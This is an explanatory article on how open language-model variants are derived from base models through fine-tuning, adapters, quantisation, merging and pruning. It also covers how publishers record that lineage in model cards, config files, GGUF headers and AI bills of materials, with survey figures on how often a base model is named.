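# Disclosing how an open model was modified from its base model

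## Base models, variants and the ways one becomes the other

An open model is a machine-learning model whose trained weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them, mostly arranged in large matrices. To produce text, a computer turns the input into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, which take up roughly 15 gibibytes at two bytes each. The publisher also supplies much smaller files that describe the shapes of the matrices and how to split text into the units the model processes.

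Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so most people who publish open models start with weights that somebody else has trained. The original weights are the base model, and the modified version is a variant. A variant can become the base model for someone else's changes, and a model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced the site's downloads and found that three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. So people often download a model from someone who had no part in training it. The information they would want depends on what that intermediary did to the weights.

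### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning continues the base model's training, adjusting its weights on new examples such as legal questions with good answers or a few thousand conversations in Welsh. The publisher can also use rewards instead of examples. A scoring system rates the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes full fine-tuning as a sum. The weights start at Φ₀ and end at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the paper's large example, that means 175 billion changes. Each one may be tiny, but the variant takes up as much disk space as the base model and has the same layout. A publisher can also freeze part of the network and train the rest. One baseline in *LoRA* trains only the last two layers of GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

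An adapter gets a similar effect from far fewer new numbers. In the design that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the base matrix W stays fixed and training produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W' = W + BA

A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. The rank r is the dimension that the two thin matrices, B and A, share. At rank 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A has the same count, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of W's two dimensions, so halving the rank to 8, the value in that paper's example, halves the size of the adapter.

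The product BA can change all 16.8 million entries in W, but each row of the change must be a weighted sum of the same 16 rows, those of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs only simple changes of this sort, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. They start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to its base. They also multiply BA by a constant, which a user has to know to apply the adapter at the right strength.

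Adapters became so common because they save storage. A GPT-3 variant stored as a rank-4 adapter on only two of the matrices in each layer takes 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy. A hundred such adapters plus one copy of the base model take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies take 35 terabytes.

Disclosure depends heavily on how the publisher releases the result. An adapter file works only when loaded with the right base model, so the publisher can hardly avoid naming one. But the publisher can also compute W + BA once, store the sum and release that. Hu and colleagues recommend computing and storing the sum for deployment because the model then runs as fast as the original. The merged file has the size and layout of a full fine-tune, and without the base model to compare against, a user can't tell from the weights that an adapter was used.

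### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, usually so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how this works in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The program divides each matrix into blocks, typically of 32 weights, and stores one scale s for each block. It stores each weight w as a code, the whole number nearest to w/s. In the simplest 4-bit format, the codes run from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies each code by s to recover the approximate weight.

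Here are four weights from one block, with a scale of 0.1:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Code | Restored weight | Error (original minus restored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The last weight has become zero. As long as a weight falls within the range of the codes, its rounding error cannot exceed half the scale, here 0.05, and the scale depends on the largest weight in the block. If the first weight had been 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would have had to be about 1, and the other three weights would all have become zero. Small blocks help because an unusually large weight then affects only the few other weights in its block. More bits also help, and Kurt gives the standard estimate that one extra bit per weight cuts the variance of the error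 to about a quarter.

Two 4-bit formats can restore different values from the same weights. A second llama.cpp format, also 4-bit, stores an offset as well as a scale for each block and uses codes from 0 to 15. With an offset of −0.21 and a scale of about 0.061, the same four weights become codes 15, 0, 9 and 3, and the restored values are 0.70, −0.21, 0.336 and −0.028. The largest error drops from 0.04 to 0.012, but each block has to store one more number. A newer family of formats, the K-quants, groups weights into superblocks of 256 with several scales inside each, and some of its members mix precisions. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) observes that nobody has explicitly set out the design decisions behind the K-quants. Kurt adds that llama.cpp keeps selected parts of a model at higher precision in all these formats.

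The methods described so far need only the weights. Others also use calibration data, sample text that the publisher runs through the model to find out which weights most need to stay accurate. The documentation of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one such method. A tool cuts the text into chunks and computes an "importance matrix" from them, which the quantiser uses when it rounds the weights. The documentation recommends text that represents the domain in which people will use the model. Two publishers who choose different texts can therefore produce different weights under the same format name. In quantisation-aware training, by contrast, the developer takes the coming loss of precision into account while still training the model. *Llamas on the Web* notes that a developer can do this for one of the standard llama.cpp formats and run the result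 in the same program, so a user who sees only the format can't tell which method produced the file.

### Merging and pruning

A merge combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic and needs no training at all. The simplest method is a weighted average of corresponding matrices:

W = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

Another method works with differences. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both fine-tunes of a common base W₀. Subtracting the base from each leaves what each fine-tune changed, and the merge adds those changes back to the base:

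W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

If a single weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in the first fine-tune and 0.45 in the second, an equal average of the fine-tunes gives 0.525. Adding both differences to the base at full strength gives 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55. When the two coefficients in the second formula add up to 1, the base cancels out and the formula reduces to the weighted average. Otherwise the result depends on the base too, so a publisher who lists only the two fine-tunes has left out one of the three models needed to reproduce the merge. Both formulas require matrices of matching shape, and in practice most merges combine related models.

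Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, which makes the model smaller and reduces the compute needed to run it. The crudest method removes the weights closest to zero, such as −0.04 in the block above. A publisher may set individual weights to zero or remove whole rows or layers, and often fine-tunes the remaining model to recover lost quality.

A model can be modified more than once. One person might fine-tune a base model, a second might merge the result with another fine-tune, and a third might quantise the merge. Longpre and colleagues attribute about 7% of downloads among the most downloaded models to ones that had been modified at least twice.

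### Distillation, borrowed architectures, converted files and chat templates

A variant is a model made by changing an existing model's weights or their numerical precision. Most cases are clear, but publishers and researchers differ in how they treat the ones below.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. If the student started from random weights, it is a new model, even if its outputs closely resemble the teacher's. If it started from the weights of a third model, it is a fine-tuned variant of that model, and the teacher was a source of training data. This is easy to get wrong because a publisher has an incentive to put the more famous teacher's name in the title. The teacher still belongs in the disclosure, but under training data rather than as the base model.

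Copying an architecture means using the same arrangement of layers and matrix shapes but training new weights from scratch. The new model contains none of the original's weights, so it is not a variant. The two can still look alike because the same software loads both and their configuration files may name the same architecture.

Converting a model to another file format is a borderline case. Many people run models from GGUF files, which, as Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains, hold both the weights and the metadata describing them. If the conversion copies every number exactly, the result is the same model in a different file format, but often it doesn't. Developers commonly train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range and coarse steps, and a converter may write float16, also 16-bit, which has finer steps but a much narrower range. Very small weights can then lose digits or become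 zero. Qwen's instructions for its own bfloat16 models offer a bfloat16 conversion as the option that "should keep most information". Under the definition above, switching from bfloat16 to float16 counts as a change of numerical precision, though a very mild one. Kurt treats a float16 GGUF file as the unquantised reference for judging all the others, which is reasonable for that purpose.

A chat template converts a conversation into the exact input format the developer trained the model on, including markers for who is speaking. Editing only the template leaves every weight unchanged, so the result does not meet the definition of a variant. But the model now receives different input, and its answers may change more than they would after a careful 8-bit quantisation. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF and interaction with Transformers*, a single GGUF file usually holds the configuration and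 the tokenizer's vocabulary as well as the weights, so a user who compares two whole files can see that they differ, but not whether the weights do. A publisher who changes the template ought to say so, even if the result isn't called a variant.

### Three definitions in use

Longpre and colleagues needed a definition of a derived model that paid annotators could apply to thousands of model pages, and they based it on inherited weights. A model is derived if it takes another model's weights and then undergoes additional training, quantisation, merging or some other adaptation. They told annotators explicitly that using the same architecture or code is not enough. They list distillation separately, as one of the training methods an annotator can tick, so a distilled student counts as derived only if it also began from another model's weights.

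*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider list, though it omits merging: fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, knowledge distillation, deduplication and "parameter sharing", which the paper defines as keeping most of a model fixed and adding a few new parameters for each task. An adapter could go under either parameter sharing or fine-tuning, since the paper's entry for fine-tuning includes parameter-efficient kinds.

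Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations that a model can have to its base: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. Hugging Face infers which one applies, or the publisher sets it by hand.

| Case | Longpre and colleagues | Ajibode and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Derived | Listed | "finetune" |
| Adapter | Derived | Listed, under two headings | "adapter" |
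| Quantisation | Derived | Listed; includes float16 | "quantized" |
| Merge | Derived | Not listed | "merge" |
| Pruning | Derived, as another adaptation | Listed | No label of its own |
| Distillation | Only if the student inherits weights | Listed | No label of its own |
| Deduplication | Not derived | Listed | No label |
| Same architecture, new weights | Not derived | Can count as a variant in practice | No label |

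Deduplication removes repeated passages from a dataset before training, so it changes the training data, not an existing model. The best-known models with "deduped" in their names belong to Pythia, a research suite from the non-profit group EleutherAI. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the suite as 16 models in eight sizes, with each size trained once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy of it. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the suite, plots the two sets side by side over the course of training. The deduplicated model is a sibling of the standard one, since neither started from the other's weights.

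Siblings came to count as variants partly because Ajibode and colleagues identified base models by the "model_type" field in the configuration file, which names an architecture. A model trained from scratch on a Llama-style architecture can carry the same value as a fine-tune of Llama. In their data, nearly 92% of the "deduplicated" models trace back to GPT-NeoX, the architecture that Pythia uses, so many of these are probably Pythia models or their descendants. They chose this field because they wanted the root of each family tree rather than the immediate parent, and because it was available for almost every model they studied. But sharing an architecture with a base model doesn't mean that a model inherited its weights.

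"Base model" is just as slippery as "variant". For Ajibode and colleagues it means an original model that nobody has modified. In the sense used here it means the immediate starting point, which may be a variant itself. Hugging Face uses both senses. Its instructions for naming a base model give Zephyr 7B Beta as the example, and that model is a fine-tune of Mistral 7B. On the other hand Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announces a switch that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantisation and leaves "just the original base models", which would hide Zephyr. (Practitioners have a third sense as well: a model before anyone has trained it to follow instructions, as opposed to the "instruct" or "chat" version.)

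The boundary between base models and variants determines who has something to disclose. Under the wide list, the publisher of a deduplicated Pythia model would have to name a base model that doesn't exist. Under Hugging Face's four relations, the publisher of a pruned model has to pick a label that describes something else, and a reader who filters for fine-tunes may get a model with missing layers. The new switch can hide only variants recorded as such on the site, so a fine-tune whose publisher never named a base model presumably stays on the list among the originals.

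For most purposes, the best test of whether a model is a variant of a base model is whether it inherited the base model's weights. The test has a factual answer even when the publisher doesn't disclose it, and a base model's flaws reach its descendants through those weights. It works less well for distilled students, which can acquire important traits from another model without inheriting its weights, and for edited chat templates, which can change what users get without altering any weights. The model card, the document a publisher releases with a model, should disclose these cases separately.

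### The base model, the method and the recipe

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) proposes mapping all public models as a graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from one model to another if somebody transformed the first one's weights into the second's. A merged model has several incoming arrows. Each arrow records the type of transformation, the training data and the optimisation settings. The graph separates three things a publisher can disclose about a modification. The base model is the point where the arrow starts, the modification method is the arrow's type, and the recipe is the training data and optimisation settings.

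A publisher can state the base model, the method or the recipe without the others. "A fine-tune of Qwen3-8B" gives the base model and the method but not the recipe. "Trained on 40,000 medical dialogues for three epochs" gives part of the recipe but not the base model. A file name that ends in "4bit" gives the method and almost nothing else.

The base model, the method and the recipe are also useful for different things. Knowing the base model lets a reader look into its ancestors. Horwitz and colleagues note that a model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, so a known bias in an ancestor is a reason to check its descendants for it. Knowing the method helps a reader anticipate the kind of change, since quantisation introduces rounding errors throughout the model, while fine-tuning adds new behaviours and perhaps removes old ones. Readers need the recipe to check or repeat the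 work.

The length of a full recipe depends heavily on the method. For a merge, anyone can recompute every weight from the parent models, the formula and the coefficients. Plain quantisation is nearly as simple. Kurt's recipe consists of a float16 input file, the official llama.cpp tool at build b7600, and the name of the format, which is the only part that varies. Calibration adds the calibration text and the way the tool splits it up; the example command in Qwen's documentation sets a chunk length of 512. Fine-tuning needs much more, including the data or the source of the rewards, the order of the examples, the learning rate, the number of passes and the software. An adapter needs all of this plus its rank, its scaling constant and a list of the matrices it modifies. Data is often what publishers are least willing or able to release, so complete recipes are hardest to get for fine-tuning.

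## Where a modification can be recorded: model cards, metadata and configuration files

The publisher of a variant can record the base model, the method and the recipe in model cards, metadata and configuration files. A wrong matrix size in a configuration file stops the model from loading, so somebody notices within minutes, but a wrong base model on a model card can stay there for years because the model still loads.

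| Place | Who usually fills it in | What uses it | Effect of a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the model card | The publisher | Human readers | None, unless a reader objects |
| Metadata at the top of the card | The publisher or the upload software | Hugging Face's search, filters and model pages | The site displays the wrong lineage |
| Model's configuration file | Training or quantisation software | The program that loads the model | Loading fails, or the output is nonsense |
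| Adapter's configuration file | Training software | The program that attaches the adapter to its base | An error if the matrix shapes differ, bad output if they match |
| Merge tool's configuration file | The person merging | The merge tool, once | None after the merge is finished |
| GGUF header | Conversion software | llama.cpp and similar programs | Loading fails for technical entries, nothing for lineage entries |
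| Chat template | The base model's developer, then whoever edits it | The program that runs the conversation | The model runs but may answer badly |

### The model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes them as structured documents that report a model's details, intended uses, evaluation conditions and limitations. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file called README.md, which the site displays as the model's front page. Hugging Face also asks publishers to cover the training settings, datasets and evaluation results. For quantised versions, its *Model(s) Release Checklist* also advises publishers to document differences in performance from the original. These are all recommendations, and publishers can leave the placeholders in the site's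 model card template unfilled.

A model card can include anything the publisher chooses to write, including details that no standard field covers. But it is also easy to copy. If someone quantises a model and reuses the original's card, the benchmark scores on the new page were measured on the original weights, and readers have no way to tell.

Outsiders can correct some of this information. Anyone can submit a benchmark score for any model, and Hugging Face marks it with a "community" badge. The scores are in small separate files that give the benchmark, value, date and source, so a quantised model can have its own score. People can also propose edits to the metadata. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face once ran a volunteer sprint to fill in missing entries by hand.

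### The lineage fields

The README file begins with a block of metadata in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. Two fields in this block concern modification. "base_model" takes the Hugging Face identifier of the base model, or a list of identifiers for a merge. "base_model_relation" takes one of the four labels described earlier. Hugging Face uses these fields to show the base model on the variant's page and to let users search for all models derived from a given model.

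If a publisher fills in only "base_model", Hugging Face infers the model's relation to its base and labels it accordingly, so a reader who sees "finetune" on a model page can't assume that the publisher chose the word. *6 Common Pitfalls in Sharing Models on Hugging Face* (2025), by FriendliAI, a company that hosts models for customers, recommends declaring the relation explicitly to avoid misclassification.

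The fields are also coarse. An identifier points to a repository, whose owner can replace the weights at any time, and the fields as documented don't include a version. A list of parents omits the coefficients of a merge. Each model can have only one relation, so a publisher who fine-tunes Qwen3-8B and releases only a 4-bit copy of the result has to choose one label for two modifications.

Bin Adil and Aamir call the base-model field "optional, unverified, and frequently absent". Even when the field is filled in, the entry can be useless. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reconstructs lineages from declared parents, and has to handle generic names such as "bert-base-uncased", paths to local folders, and models that list themselves as their own parent. The folder paths probably come from software, since many libraries write metadata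 automatically at upload. A library that loaded the base model from the publisher's hard disk may record that location, which nobody else can use.

### Configuration files

Most models for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, come with a file called config.json. It lists the architecture, the number of layers, the matrix sizes and the number format. Quantisation tools that work with this library add a block of settings to the file, typically the method, the number of bits and the number of weights that share a scale. For some methods, the block can also include the name of the calibration dataset. The entries needed for loading are among the most dependable records of a modification, because the program can't unpack the weights without them. The name of the calibration dataset is less dependable, because the model loads without it.

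Fine-tuning doesn't normally change the shape of any matrix, so a full fine-tune's configuration file can be identical to the base model's.

The architecture entry only selects the code that runs the model. People often misread it as naming the parent model, but "llama" doesn't prove that a model was derived from Meta's Llama. OpenLLaMA's matrices have the same shapes as Llama's, but its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir included it in their reference collection of 37 foundation models because a careless lineage test would wrongly identify it as a relative of Llama. Different matrix shapes are more informative than matching ones, because they rule out one model being a plain fine-tune or quantisation of the other, though it could still be a pruned version.

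Adapters are better documented. The usual training library, PEFT, writes an adapter_config.json file that records the base model's identifier or path, the rank, the scaling constant and which matrices the adapter modifies. A user needs no other settings to apply the adapter, but the file contains nothing about the training data. Once the publisher merges the adapter into the base weights and releases the result, no program needs the file, so the publisher can leave it out.

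The same thing happens with merges, where more is lost. mergekit, the standard merging tool, works from a short file that specifies the whole merge: the parent models, the formula and the coefficients. The merged model runs without this file, though some publishers post it. Bin Adil and Aamir used such files as ground truth for a method that estimates merge coefficients from weights.

### The GGUF header

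A GGUF file begins with a header of named entries. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires only the architecture, the data alignment, the dimensions that the architecture needs, and, for quantised models, the version of the quantisation format. Entries about the model's lineage are optional, and a program should treat a missing entry as unknown.

The optional entries are more detailed than Hugging Face's fields. A publisher can give the number of parent models and, for each, a name, author, version, organisation and repository address. Other entries record who quantised the model, the goal of any fine-tuning and the training datasets. Separate "source" entries identify the model that the file was converted from. llama.cpp's *gguf-py*, which the conversion script uses, can copy detailed descriptions of base models and datasets into the header if the publisher supplies them.

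The specification also makes the architecture mistake easy to make, because it defines "general.basename" as "The base model name / architecture of the model", which are two different things. Its file naming convention has a similar problem. A file name should list the base name, size, fine-tune, version and encoding in that order, and the specification includes a small program to split names into these parts. One of the program's test cases is Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B, a fine-tune of Llama 3. The expected result gives "Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3" as the base name and leaves the fine-tune part empty. ggml warns that the convention is meant for human readers and that names won't always parse correctly.

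The GGUF specification is even less settled for adapters. Its section on LoRA is a to-do note suggesting that the metadata should match an adapter to one exact model "so that it can't be misapplied".

The header of a GGUF file is easy to change. The Debian Linux manual pages describe a tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata. Its options can replace the model's name, description or chat template, and delete any entry by name. This is useful, for example, for repairing a broken template without converting the whole model again. But the GGUF specification has no standard entry for recording that someone edited the header.

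### Chat templates

The chat template can be stored in its own file, chat_template.jinja, or, in an older format, in a field of tokenizer_config.json. In a GGUF file, it is a header entry. FriendliAI warns that a chat model without a template may not work as expected, and that a missing or incorrect end marker can produce endless output. Users notice these problems, but if a template has lost one instruction, the answers are still fluent and only slightly worse, and users are likely to blame the model.

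Model cards, metadata and configuration files have no standard way to record whether the template is the base model's own or an edited version. If the base model is known and its template is still online, a user can check by comparing the two, which takes a minute.

Some behaviour depends on settings that the files often lack. *What's in a GGUF*, by NobodyWho, a developer of software for running models, points out that many GGUF files omit the order of the sampling steps, the rules for choosing each next word. The program running the model then uses llama.cpp's default order. The header also doesn't describe the format in which a model calls external tools, so developers write special code for each model family.

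### A worked example

Suppose that an invented company, Northgate, fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on questions about tenancy law and publishes the result as Tenancy-8B. A volunteer called pennyweight then converts it to a 4-bit GGUF file. The metadata on pennyweight's model card looks like this:

```
license: apache-2.0
pipeline_tag: text-generation
base_model: northgate/Tenancy-8B
base_model_relation: quantized
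```

The header of the file includes these entries:

```
general.architecture          qwen3
general.name                  Tenancy 8B
general.quantized_by          pennyweight
general.quantization_version  2
general.file_type             15  (mostly Q4_K_M)
general.base_model.count      1
general.base_model.0.name     Qwen3 8B
tokenizer.chat_template       (full text of the template)
quantize.imatrix.dataset      calibration.txt
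quantize.imatrix.chunks_count 500
```

Pennyweight has filled in both of Hugging Face's lineage fields, but the card and the header list different base models. The card lists the immediate parent, Tenancy-8B. The header lists Qwen3 8B, perhaps because the conversion software copied the entry from Northgate's card, where it was correct. A program that used only the header would omit the fine-tuning step from the lineage.

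llama.cpp's quantisation tool wrote the two entries that begin with "quantize.imatrix", as it does when it uses an importance matrix. They show that pennyweight used calibration data, and they give the name of the text file and the number of chunks, but not the text itself.

Here is what a user still can't tell:

| Question | What the metadata offers |
|---|---|
| Which version of Tenancy-8B did pennyweight start from? | Only the repository's name |
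| What did Northgate train it on? | Nothing; the answer is on Northgate's card, if anywhere |
| What kind of text did pennyweight calibrate on? | Only a file name and the number of chunks |
| Which version of the quantisation tool? | Only the version of the quantisation format |
| Is the chat template Northgate's own? | The full text, but not where it came from |
| How accurate is the model after quantisation? | Nothing |

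Pennyweight could answer every question except the one about Northgate's training data in a few sentences of ordinary text: "Made from the 3 March version of Tenancy-8B with llama.cpp build b8100. The importance matrix comes from 500 chunks of English housing judgments. I didn't change the chat template. On 400 held-out tenancy questions this file gets 81% right and the 16-bit original gets 83%." Pennyweight already knows most of this, though the evaluation takes work.

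### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies keep inventories of the components in their products, called software bills of materials, so that they can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product. Two of the main standards for these inventories, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now also cover AI models.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX over 82 meetings. The group considered 103 candidate fields and deliberately favoured adoption over completeness. It made only five of the 20 fields for AI models compulsory, choosing ones that real projects were likely to have. That is a sensible way to get a standard used, but it lets publishers decide whether to disclose modifications. The field for training, *informationAboutTraining*,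 is a single string of free text, with fine-tuning among the examples of what to put there. Software can check little more than whether the string exists. By contrast, the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require exactly one concluded licence for every model, meaning the licence that the record's author has determined to apply.

CycloneDX has a more natural place to record a parent model. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a fictional text-to-speech model whose "pedigree" section lists the base model with its version number, 0.9.0, and links to the base model's own card and to a record of how that model was made. Pennyweight could use the same structure to point to one version of Tenancy-8B, and Northgate could use it to point to Qwen3-8B.

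Both standards are weaker on data. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme, objects that SPDX treats datasets as static files and that CycloneDX can't express what role a dataset played, such as training or testing. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extend CycloneDX with a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte changes. A hash would identify the version of Tenancy-8B that pennyweight used. Their scheme also has an entry for quantisation, but it is listed with runtime settings such as batch size and hardware. It describes how somebody ran the model and doesn't record who changed the weights or how.

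Few publishers will write such records by hand, so the OWASP GenAI Security Project offers a tool that builds a CycloneDX record from a Hugging Face repository and scores its completeness. Erfan and colleagues ran the tool on 97,940 models. Every record contained the required structural fields, and the average score was 54 out of 100. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text. The tool must have caused some of the gaps, because it left the field for intended use empty in all 97,940 records, although plenty of model cards discuss intended use. The fields that Erfan and colleagues tabulate don't include the base model, and quantised copies were prominent among the 269 top-scoring models, so a high score is no evidence that anyone recorded the modification.

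### Records made by an observer

Every kind of record described so far depends on the publisher's honesty, or on software that reads what the publisher wrote. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove that dependence by having a third party run the training and write the record.

A developer sends the platform a base model, a dataset and settings such as the number of passes over the data. The platform runs the training in a closed container and notes the software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, puts the hashes in a CycloneDX record and signs the record cryptographically. Anyone can later check the signature and compare the recorded hashes with those of their own files. If the developer claims to have started from Qwen3-8B, a sceptic can hash the public Qwen3-8B file and see whether the result matches the hash in the record.

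The platform can only vouch for what it controls, so developers can't run code of their own on it. It currently accepts a few approved workflows for classification and regression in TensorFlow, an older machine-learning framework, on tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and nobody could use it today to fine-tune a model like Tenancy-8B. The signed record also stops at the end of training. When pennyweight quantises the model at home, the hash no longer matches and the chain breaks. And a hash proves which dataset went in, but someone still has to look inside the dataset to learn what it contains. (Whether an outsider can rebuild a file from its documentation is a separate matter, for the tests of published files.)

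### Model Maps

The lineage fields record where a model's weights came from, but models also influence each other through data. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes documenting both in one graph. The nodes are models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and commercial AI services. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influenced the making of the second. Each arrow has one of 13 types, such as training on a dataset, generating data with a model, filtering data with a model, or distillation. Whoever draws the map can attach a date, a quotation as evidence and the developer's reason for the choice.

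Hong and colleagues mapped 15 model families by hand, using the developers' technical reports and other research publications. They recorded 1,161 artifacts and 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the final model. The map of Alpaca, a 2023 model, has six nodes, while the map of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with unusually full documentation, has 681.

The OLMo 3 map shows that a base-model field can omit models used to prepare training data. The developers avoided using Llama models directly because they found Llama's licence too restrictive. But part of their fine-tuning data came from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which took prompts from another dataset, Big-Math. Big-Math's makers had rewritten some of the prompts with Llama 3.1. No Llama weights are involved, so an accurate "base_model" entry would not reveal this use of Llama. Whether it breaches the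 licence is a legal question, and Hong and colleagues raise a breach only as a possibility.

For the modifications that produce most variants, though, the scheme is less specific than Hugging Face's. Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation and merging all share one type, "model adaptation". The arrow from Qwen3-8B to Tenancy-8B and the arrow from Tenancy-8B to pennyweight's file would look the same unless somebody added a description, which Hong and colleagues allow by deliberately keeping the format flexible. They don't count shared architecture as a dependency, for lack of evidence that it affects a model's outputs.

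The maps also leave out whatever their sources leave out. Closed models have small maps because their developers disclose little, so a model with a small map may have more ancestors than the map shows. Drawing a map of several hundred nodes is a research project. A volunteer who quantises models won't do it, but could link to a map that the base model's developer had already drawn.

### Free text or structured fields

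Structured fields are useful because software can act on them. If somebody discovers a flaw in Qwen3-8B, a program can follow the base-model fields to Tenancy-8B and then to pennyweight's file, and warn the people who downloaded either. Free text makes this much harder, since one publisher writes "Qwen3-8B", another "Qwen 3 (8B)" and a third "the new Qwen". Publishers who fill in a form are also less likely to forget details such as the calibration data.

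One argument for free text is that it already works better than one might expect. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examines a test in which programs have to name the base model of 2,055 variants, nearly all of them fine-tunes. The test's designers had removed the metadata block from the model cards but left the text. Simply listing the model identifiers in the text in order of appearance found the right base model for 54.3% of the variants, almost always as the first identifier. A trained method that used the graph of relations between models ranked the right base model first for only 44% of them.

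That result also shows the limit of free text. For the other 45.7% of variants, the method couldn't extract the right identifier. Better software would recover some base models that publishers named informally, but not those they never mentioned.

Fields suit whatever identifies something exactly: the parent and its version, the method, the tool's build number and a hash of the file. The data, the reasons and the test results are better left to prose. Form designers can't anticipate every detail (nobody in 2019 would have included a field for the importance matrix), and a compulsory field tends to attract filler, as the 99.78% of empty descriptions suggest. On Hugging Face, the most useful addition would be a version next to "base_model", because a user who wants to compare chat templates or measure how much quantisation degraded the model has to start from the right copy of the parent.

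## Surveys of public repositories: how often the modification is stated

Only about 26% to 30% of the repositories on Hugging Face have metadata that names a base model. Ajibode and colleagues found the modification method for 29% of the language models they studied, but nearly half of those cases are based on a configuration entry that is probably unrelated to any modification. Such counts vary with where the researchers looked and which models they excluded.

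### The base model

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licence audit, examined the metadata tags of 1,922,385 models and found a base-model tag on 568,496 (29.6%) and a training-dataset tag on 7.1%. *TensorDex* (2026), which proposes a more compact way to store models, covered all 2,751,212 repositories on the site in March 2026 and found lineage metadata on 25.8%. If both counted the same tags, repositories with a stated parent grew by about 140,000 while the total grew by about 830,000, so about one in six new repositories named a parent. This comparison is rough because *TensorDex* counts "model-family information", which may not match the base-model tag exactly.

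Bin Adil and Aamir repeat a widespread claim in July 2026 that over 60% of models have no stated parent. They credit Horwitz and colleagues, who proposed the atlas of models in 2025, but the calculation probably comes from an appendix of *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (May 2024), an earlier paper with Horwitz as first author. Of about 800,000 models, roughly 290,000 had no model card. The researchers used Llama 3 to search the other 510,000 cards and found no useful information about a pre-trained model in about 35% of them. The two groups total about 470,000 models, or 60%.

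The original figure was "about 60%", which describes the site in 2024 and counts models whose cards were missing or uninformative. The same appendix gives a stricter estimate, because even informative cards often named the root of the family tree instead of the immediate parent. After checking 500 randomly chosen cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, which would be at most about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total.

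| Count | Repositories | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* | About 800,000, in 2024 | Text of the model cards | About 40% had useful information; at most about 20% named the parent |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1,922,385 | Base-model tag | 29.6% had one |
| *TensorDex* | 2,751,212, in March 2026 | Lineage metadata | 25.8% had some |

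None of these studies could separate variants from models trained from scratch, which have no base model to name. Erfan and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the site's largest task groups, and people commonly train small reinforcement learning models from random weights. The share of variants without a stated base model must therefore be lower than the 74% of repositories without lineage metadata, but nobody has measured by how much. Projects such as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* try to infer the missing metadata.

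### The modification method

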